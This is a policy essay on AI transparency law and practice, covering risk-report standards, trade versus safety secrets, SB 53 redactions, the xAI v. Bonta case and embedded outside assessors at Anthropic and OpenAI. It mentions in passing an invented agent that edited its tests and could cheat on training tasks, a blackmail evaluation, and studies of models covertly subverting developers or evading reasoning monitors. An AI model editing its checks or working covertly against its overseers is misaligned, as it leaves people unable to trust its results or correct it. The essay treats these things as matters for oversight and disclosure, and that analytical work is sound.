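Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for the risk reports that large developers would publish every six months. A reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk similarly to someone with all the developer's information. Developers could still redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, and outside evaluators would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential.

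This standard resembles the question about vaguer statements, because a developer can be vague only if readers would still reach about the same conclusion. It could also lead developers to disclose facts about training, since a report that gave the invented agent's blackmail score but omitted its training on similar scenarios would mislead readers about the risk. However, the standard covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Readers also can't tell on their own whether a developer has met it, which is why Anthropic wants an independent evaluator to review each report.

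Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors a larger role for the government. Its blueprint (ARI, 2026) combines minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent checks with federal visibility into how companies develop frontier AI.

Davies and Bearman propose more specific disclosures, though only about written reasoning. Starting from 21 candidates, they chose five indicators:

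- whether qualified outsiders have access to the reasoning and to relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
- how well it reflects what the model actually computes;
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses;
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

They accept that developers have good reasons to keep the raw reasoning from the public, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company covered all five, but at least one had reported each. Public pressure has limits, though. OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for reporting the decline in GPT-6 Astra, but it had released the model despite that decline.

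The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls for the most disclosure. It is part of Plan A, the proposed international agreement on AI, and would require frontier developers to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and some settings would stay secret. The plan treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than covert projects. It argues that publication would let outside experts check safety claims properly, leave public evidence of any hidden loyalties, and give companies less reason to race for secrets they couldn't keep.

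They also doubt that secrecy works well. By their very rough estimate, about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under their plan. If researchers worked inside a secured site and only redacted reports came out, 47% would still leak, and 14% would leak even if the researchers couldn't leave. If those numbers are right, a secured site with redacted reports would protect only another fifth of the progress. But the plan assumes that the American and Chinese governments can already see how each other's large data centres use their chips. No agreement currently allows this, so the plan offers little support for publishing training recipes now.

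### Whether harmless facts add up to a recipe

Proposals that sort details one at a time all face the objection that an imitator can combine the published details. Suppose a training method involves ten choices, each with four plausible options, and a developer publishes one vague statement about each choice that rules out two of its options. If the choices depend on each other so strongly that an imitator has to test whole combinations, each statement only halves the number to test, but the ten together reduce it from 4¹⁰, about a million, to 2¹⁰, about a thousand.

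If the imitator can test each choice separately, the same ten statements save much less, reducing the number of experiments from 40 to 20. Real training is somewhere in between, because some settings work only in combination while others hardly affect each other.

The objection also applies more to some details than to others. An imitator learns almost nothing about how to make an agent capable from knowing whether graders could read the reasoning or whether the tasks resembled the safety tests, even after combining this with many other facts. The danger comes from facts about computing, the number of tasks, how tasks were generated and which approaches failed. These facts can also accumulate over time. A developer that publishes the number of tasks for every version alongside its benchmark scores gives rivals several points on a scaling curve, even if it never publishes the curve.

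Supporters of disclosure can reply that somebody should review the disclosures together. Before a developer published a new fact, a reviewer would ask how much work it would save a team that already had all the other public information. The developer's staff could do this for its own documents, but only someone with a view across companies could do it for the whole industry. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a developer that redacted a publication would have to send the full version to a senior official in the Commerce Department. That official would see what every company considered too sensitive to publish, although the section on redactions doesn't require the official to look for dangerous combinations of facts.

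A reviewer who asked only whether a new fact adds to the recipe would usually find that it does, and might block disclosures that readers need. If the disclosures together reveal too much, the reviewer should remove whatever contributes most to the recipe and least to accountability. For the invented agent, the reviewer would cut the explanation of how the developer generated tasks before cutting the sentence about graders. Joint review also can't stop an open-weight developer elsewhere from supplying the missing detail.

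Reviewers could test what a proposed disclosure adds by giving one AI agent all the public documents and another the same documents plus the disclosure, then comparing how far each gets in reproducing the method. Epoch AI gave its models 3,000 chip-hours each, which would cost $6,000 at $2 an hour, so a developer could afford to repeat the test several times to reduce the role of luck. But agents are improving quickly, and one that can't reproduce the method in 2026 might be able to in 2028 from the same documents.

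## Trade secrets, safety secrets and redactions

A developer may leave a detail out of a safety document because it is a trade secret, valuable only while competitors lack it, or because it could be dangerous if it spread. The second kind can be called a safety secret, though that isn't a legal term. The two kinds need protection from different people. A developer can explain a trick that defeats its safeguards to a competitor, which may have the same weakness to fix, but shouldn't explain it to the public. It can share a trade secret with almost anyone who promises not to use it or pass it on. Money can also make up for the loss of a trade secret, but not for the spread of a dangerous method.

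Four passages from the invented developer's files illustrate the difference:

| Passage | Would a competitor gain? | Would an attacker gain? | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prices it pays for tasks | Yes | No | Trade secret |
| An instruction that gets the agent to write malware | Hardly | Yes | Safety secret |
| How a second model chose obstacles for the agent in training | Yes | Yes, if the attacker trains agents | Both |
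| "Graders could read the reasoning in 8% of tasks" | No | No | Neither |

The developer would probably most like to hide the last passage, because it is embarrassing. The level of detail matters too. "A second model made the tasks harder" would reveal very little, while an account of how that model chose the obstacles could be both a trade secret and a safety secret.

If the developer redacts that account and labels it "removed for public safety", the label is true even if the developer cared only about competitors and chose the reason that sounded better. Similarly, a "trade secret" label doesn't show that the developer ignored the danger, since commercial value may have been easier to explain. If other developers later publish the same method and the passage stays redacted, both reasons for withholding it become much weaker.

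### SB 53's redaction clause

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a developer redact documents it publishes under the law when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

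The invented developer could write "Removed: trade secret." Or it could write:

"We removed about 150 words on how we generated the tasks for our hacking tests, because competitors could copy the method. The results above don't depend on it."

Readers of the longer note learn how much is missing, what the missing material is about and whether it affects the conclusion. The clause doesn't clearly rule out the shorter note.

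The word "necessary" should stop a developer from removing a whole page to protect one sentence, but the clause doesn't require the developer to show anyone the full text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper without having read the removed text.

Leaving a passage out from the start is easier still. SB 53 doesn't require an account of training, so a developer that never writes one has nothing to redact, justify or keep. The clause therefore mainly burdens developers that write detailed documents.

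The EU's Code lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from their public summaries. The safeguards ground is narrower than California's "public safety" ground. Publishing a way to train hacking agents would be dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the safeguards on the developer's own model, so the developer would have to rely on the commercial ground to withhold it. The Code also doesn't require signatories to mark or justify what they remove. But the AI Office receives the full report, so at least one outside reader can tell whether the summary is fair.

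### Can trade secrets empty a transparency law?

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that the bill's exemption for trade secrets could defeat its purpose. Hattingh also examined similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. This can include computing power, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain ability may qualify.

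An honest redaction can therefore hide the information the public most needs. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge the test. A less honest company could also claim secrecy for information that probably doesn't qualify, because usually nobody rules on the claim until a case reaches court. Companies have made broad claims of this kind about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the algorithms that US courts use in sentencing.

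Hattingh proposes two remedies. One is an exception for the public interest. A developer couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety. The other remedy is a procedure for checking redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions and reasons to the attorney general.
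2. The attorney general assesses them.
3. If the attorney general disagrees, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow the government to contest claims of secrecy, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

Developers might object that the exception would force them to reveal valuable secrets. Hattingh replies that it would apply only when a secret was essential to the public's understanding, a vaguer statement would not be enough, and no other ground for redaction was available. Developers would also still decide much of what went into the document.

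That freedom also weakens the proposal, because a developer that expected a redaction to be rejected could write less. The exception would work much better alongside a duty to answer specific questions, such as whether graders could read the model's reasoning. A company could also relabel a trade secret as a danger to public safety. To prevent this, the attorney general's staff would have to judge how dangerous a training method was, which is harder than judging whether competitors would want it.

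California adopted neither remedy. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act includes part of the second, since a Commerce Department official would receive the unredacted version.

### What developers have redacted

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 contains an example of a pure safety secret. A tester asked an early version of the model how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies, and the model answered. OpenAI printed the outline of the answer but replaced the chemical's name, ingredients, equipment and instructions with placeholders. It withheld these details so that readers couldn't make the chemical, a reason so obvious that nobody needed to check it. Readers could still see that the model had complied, which was the point of the example.

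The reasons for the redactions are less obvious in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025. The report considered whether Anthropic's models might, on their own initiative, undermine the people and organisations using them. The evaluator METR read an unredacted draft and told Anthropic whether it thought the planned redactions were appropriate. According to METR's review, Anthropic based its case mostly on information it then published, and partly on a small amount of text it withheld.

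One item METR saw was how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in methods, so competitors could use the figure to estimate how fast Anthropic's methods were improving. The figure was also evidence about safety, because part of Anthropic's argument was that the new model continued a line of earlier ones, and a very large jump in effective compute would have weakened it. Unlike the public, METR could check this. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and called the access and the openness about redactions a major improvement on earlier practice.

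METR also asked about matters that Anthropic hadn't redacted. In one case, its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make written reasoning harder to monitor. A reviewer who only compared the two versions of the report would have missed this, because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed it either.

METR wrote the October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and Anthropic made the redactions. Anthropic said the redacted passages could speed up other developers. That reason covers both trade secrets and safety secrets, because Anthropic would lose part of its lead and also believes that faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. METR at least warned readers that much of its best evidence was missing.

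### xAI's property claim

The most important legal test of these questions so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires public summaries of training data and has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no secrets. It then asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models.

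xAI's property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data Monsanto had submitted while the law promised secrecy could be a taking, for which the company could seek compensation. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted later, when the law no longer made that promise.

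The *Monsanto* case is another reason for Hattingh's worry about SB 53. If laws let developers keep every trade secret now, developers may later argue that they invested in reliance on those laws. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Philip Morris in 2002. Massachusetts wanted to be able to publish the ingredients of cigarettes and had never promised to keep them secret. The court still found that the company could reasonably expect secrecy, because American law had traditionally allowed it.

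xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its secrets outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument about a trade secret. xAI's other argument is more conventional. It contends that the law interferes with its secrets so severely that this amounts to a taking. Courts judge such claims by three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about a plan to build a tower over Grand Central Terminal in New York.

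One factor is the economic harm that disclosure could cause the owner. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson (2026) quotes xAI as saying that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so xAI could, for example, disclose that it filters its data without explaining a new filtering method.

Courts also consider the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. xAI doubts that the public would understand or care about the summaries. Hattingh replies that the summaries could help people notice a model's biases or find out whether it was trained on the tests used to evaluate it. He concedes that this benefit is less immediate than that of a food ingredient list, and that confidential disclosure to a regulator might provide some of it.

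The remaining factor is whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation that the law would protect the secret. xAI argues that it did, and that it learned of AB 2013 only after a full calendar year in business. In reply, Hattingh points to California's many other disclosure laws, covering products from cookware to pesticides, and to the lack of any tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data. xAI's argument is stronger for older models, because AB 2013 reaches back to 2022 and a company can't undo having offered a model then.

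Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified its own secrets specifically enough. It hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

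A law that required more detail would be easier to challenge in court. If California ordered the invented developer to publish its exact filtering rule and mixture of tasks (level 4), the developer could identify the secret precisely and explain how a competitor would use it. The Constitution therefore gives the most protection to the details that would most help an imitator. By contrast, a developer would struggle to explain what competitors would gain from knowing that graders had read the model's reasoning.

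xAI also argued that AB 2013 was too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset". The judge noted that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. A developer of agents might have a better case, since nobody can tell from the law whether 40,000 training tasks count as data.

### xAI's speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three standards a court might use:

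- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the state can require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this.

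Bernal started from strict scrutiny, the default in his circuit for laws that make companies inform the public directly. But he found that AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, because people could use the summaries to choose between AI models. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He didn't believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information, but thought it too early to tell whether California had required more than it needed. xAI had shown only "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which fell short of the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

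xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It argued that the state's only interest was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). A group of AI researchers and organisations supported California. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their argument that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic facts about its data, partly because the model may have trained on the benchmarks used to test it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which urges a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products.

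The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

If the court applied strict scrutiny and ruled broadly for xAI, companies could use the decision against other AI transparency laws, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A ruling that California's data-summary law was too vague, or that it took xAI's trade secrets, would probably threaten those laws less. The lawyers and campaigners Transformer interviewed expected California to win.

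### What the climate-disclosure ruling suggests

Nine days before that hearing, another panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and the financial risks they face from climate change. The decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, was also about a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only which claims were likely to succeed. It has no direct effect on AB 2013, but its reasoning transfers to AI fairly easily:

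| What companies had to disclose | The court's view | A similar question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Probably lawful | Did your training tasks resemble your safety tests? |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Probably unlawful | How did your supplier make the tasks it sold you? |
| Financial risks from climate change | Probably unlawful | How likely is your agent to cause a catastrophe? |

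WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's reporting of its own emissions as commercial speech because those emissions were facts about its operations and mattered to investors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. It applied strict scrutiny to reporting of other companies' emissions because it found them too loosely connected to the reporting company and its investors.

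The requirement to disclose predictions about climate risk also failed in court. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies had to speculate about future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make value judgements on a politically contested subject. It thought the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly instead.

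AB 2013 looks fairly safe by this reasoning, because most of the items it requires are facts about what a developer did. But California has less evidence that the summaries achieve anything, and its argument is about people choosing an AI model, not investors.

SB 53 may be more exposed to a speech claim, since it requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an earlier case where the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers use their own frameworks, and that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than informing investors. SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 from a property claim because it exempts trade secrets, but it is probably less safe from a speech claim.

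Narrow questions about past training would fare better than demands for predictions or for a training recipe. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to connect those facts to the product. Confidential reports to officials may be safer still, because Bernal distinguished them from statements that companies must make to the public, and a developer that tells an official a trade secret in confidence still has the secret.

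### Could a government forbid publication?

People who consider training methods dangerous might want the government to stop developers from publishing them. In the United States, this would run into the rule against prior restraints, which are court orders or licensing requirements that block publication in advance. Courts presume that these restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified such an order.

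The best-known exception is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public documents and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out.

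Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". A recipe for training an agent likewise helps an imitator avoid dead ends. The order protected the information for only six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same content. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ever decided whether Warren had been right.

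*Bernstein v. United States* began when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm time limits and didn't provide for proper court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision isn't binding.

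Code may also get less protection than prose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court might therefore treat 40,000 working training environments (level 5) differently from a written explanation (level 3).

The government would have a weaker case for stopping the hypothetical developer from publishing its method than it had against *The Progressive*. No equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act makes training methods secret as soon as someone invents them, and the harm would depend on a stranger having the chips, skill and intention to use the method. Congress could pass a licensing law, but the law would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge to avoid the problems in Bernstein's case. A narrow ban,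 such as one on publishing environments that train agents to break into networks, would be the easiest to defend in court.

Other federal controls have large gaps. Export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on exporting the weights of advanced models, but exempted models that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned the controls that May.

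Most withholding is therefore voluntary for the company, but not for its staff. An engineer who published the invented developer's recipe could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, even if the government could not stop the company from publishing it. The government can use such agreements too. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld one between the CIA and Frank Snepp, a former officer who had published a book without submitting it for review.

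Officials can also request redactions without ordering them. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave the detailed methods out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals held the papers back while experts discussed how to give the details only to people who needed them, but nobody found a workable system. The board reversed its advice after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

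## Confidential access for officials and outside assessors

In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies began trying to give the details to a few readers and only the conclusions to everyone else, which the bird flu experts had been unable to arrange.

For the invented terminal agent, it could work as follows. The developer claims that the agent can't cheat on its training tasks. An assessor visits the developer's office, picks 1,000 of the 40,000 tasks at random and reads their tests on the developer's machines. It turns out that the agent could have passed 30 of them without doing the work. The assessor publishes this:

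"We examined 1,000 randomly chosen training tasks. The agent could cheat on 3% of them, which suggests there are about 1,200 such tasks in the full set. The developer's claim is wrong."

Customers can act on that statement, and competitors learn nothing from it about how to write the tasks.

### What confidential access needs

The assessor needs access to the right evidence, since the 3% would mean little if the developer had picked the 1,000 tasks. Access also has to begin early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can check by querying the model. For example, its monitors may not cover every use of the model inside the company.

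Competence depends partly on staff numbers. Reading all 40,000 tasks at five minutes each would take one person about 83 working weeks. Independence means that the assessor can publish a finding that the developer's claim is wrong without risking its income or its next contract. Secure handling means that the visit doesn't make the files easier to steal. The assessor also needs the freedom to publish, because reporting only to the developer would make it a consultant.

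Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the findings must influence the company's decisions. If the invented developer read the assessor's report and then trained its next agent on the same 1,200 faulty tasks, the visit would have achieved very little.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving it. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their conclusions.

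*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

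Under earlier, formally stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic so far took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

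This was the report from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR explains that the company had the right to remove any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories announced in October. The report therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic would remove under the narrower terms. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

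Confidential access still helped the public learn how the public and private versions of a risk report differed, which nobody could have found from the public version alone. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's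 early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
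- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

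Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full list of conditions. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can have intellectual property and other non-public information redacted. Transluce can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

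Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for those models either, so the public could hear nothing about a dangerous model that OpenAI kept to itself, even if Transluce had examined it.

Apollo Research has a different restriction, which is that it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer mentions that the agent edited its tests for two weeks before anyone noticed. Under this rule, an assessor would have to find evidence of this in the training records or ask the company to confirm it. If the company declined, the assessor could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to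 the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI can also ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's September principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if the assessor has found a way for attackers to get around a safeguard. It makes less sense for the finding that 3% of training tasks had bad tests, since no attacker could exploit that and customers might be relying on the agent in the meantime.

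Critics say this isn't the access Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

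### Whether the assessors see training methods

Both companies' arrangements extend to training. Amodei's pledge, quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. But METR's November assessment was about the pace of Anthropic's research and didn't set out to judge whether particular environments or graders were sound.

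OpenAI's arrangement is narrower but deals more directly with training. Apollo will first test the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control. To do this, it gets training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages), relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. METR gets checkpoints, recorded attempts from the training run and the monitoring records. Depending on what counts as relevant, Apollo could see level 5 material, while its public report might describe, at level 2 or 3, what the training rewarded.

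| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | The EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Set separately for each assessor | Documents on request, and models for evaluation |
| Competence | Six specialists | Specialists, including six from Apollo | A small safety team for more than 30 companies |
| Independence | No payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic controls the access | No payment to Transluce, but OpenAI approves its staff | A public authority with legal powers |
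| Secure handling | Company laptops and offices | An on-site environment | The office holds the files and must keep them secret |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions and delays; Transluce can't report on internal-only models | Restricted by its duty of confidentiality |
| Training methods | Covered by the pledge | Covered for particular questions | Mostly levels 2 and 3 |

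The AI Office has the strongest legal position but the fewest experts per company. Outside assessors have more expertise and can tell the public more, but they have no legal right of access. The two are more useful together than either is alone, because an official who had read METR's or Apollo's findings would know much better what to demand.

### The White House accord

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

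The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December could begin by checking whether the company follows its own policy, but would have to start again if the January standards required something else.

A pledge to partner with an auditor also does not specify who may read the training files or what the auditor may publish. Those terms are left to the contract. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of fulfilling it. A company could offer far less than OpenAI does and still hire an auditor by the deadline. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and METR already works with at least two of the six companies.

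### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

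The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. NPR reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

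Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an assessor can still send something the rules don't allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. To judge the accounts, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies said at the time.

Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor now have a strong reason to say less. The terms of Apollo's pilot could add to this, because if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored a faulty grader would have to let the company know first. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues is easier to follow, but Anthropic's employees also have contracts,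 and a vague permission can lead to the same kind of dispute.

### Whistleblower channels

An employee who can't safely talk to an assessor may still be able to go to the authorities. The safety staff whom SB 53 protects can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company with the power to act. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update anyone who uses it every month, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

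Outside assessors aren't on the list. If Korbak's account is right, SB 53's protection might not have applied to the messages to METR, even though METR was on site to look for safety problems. Legislators could fix this by protecting communication with any assessor the company has appointed, as long as the assessor has to keep trade secrets confidential.

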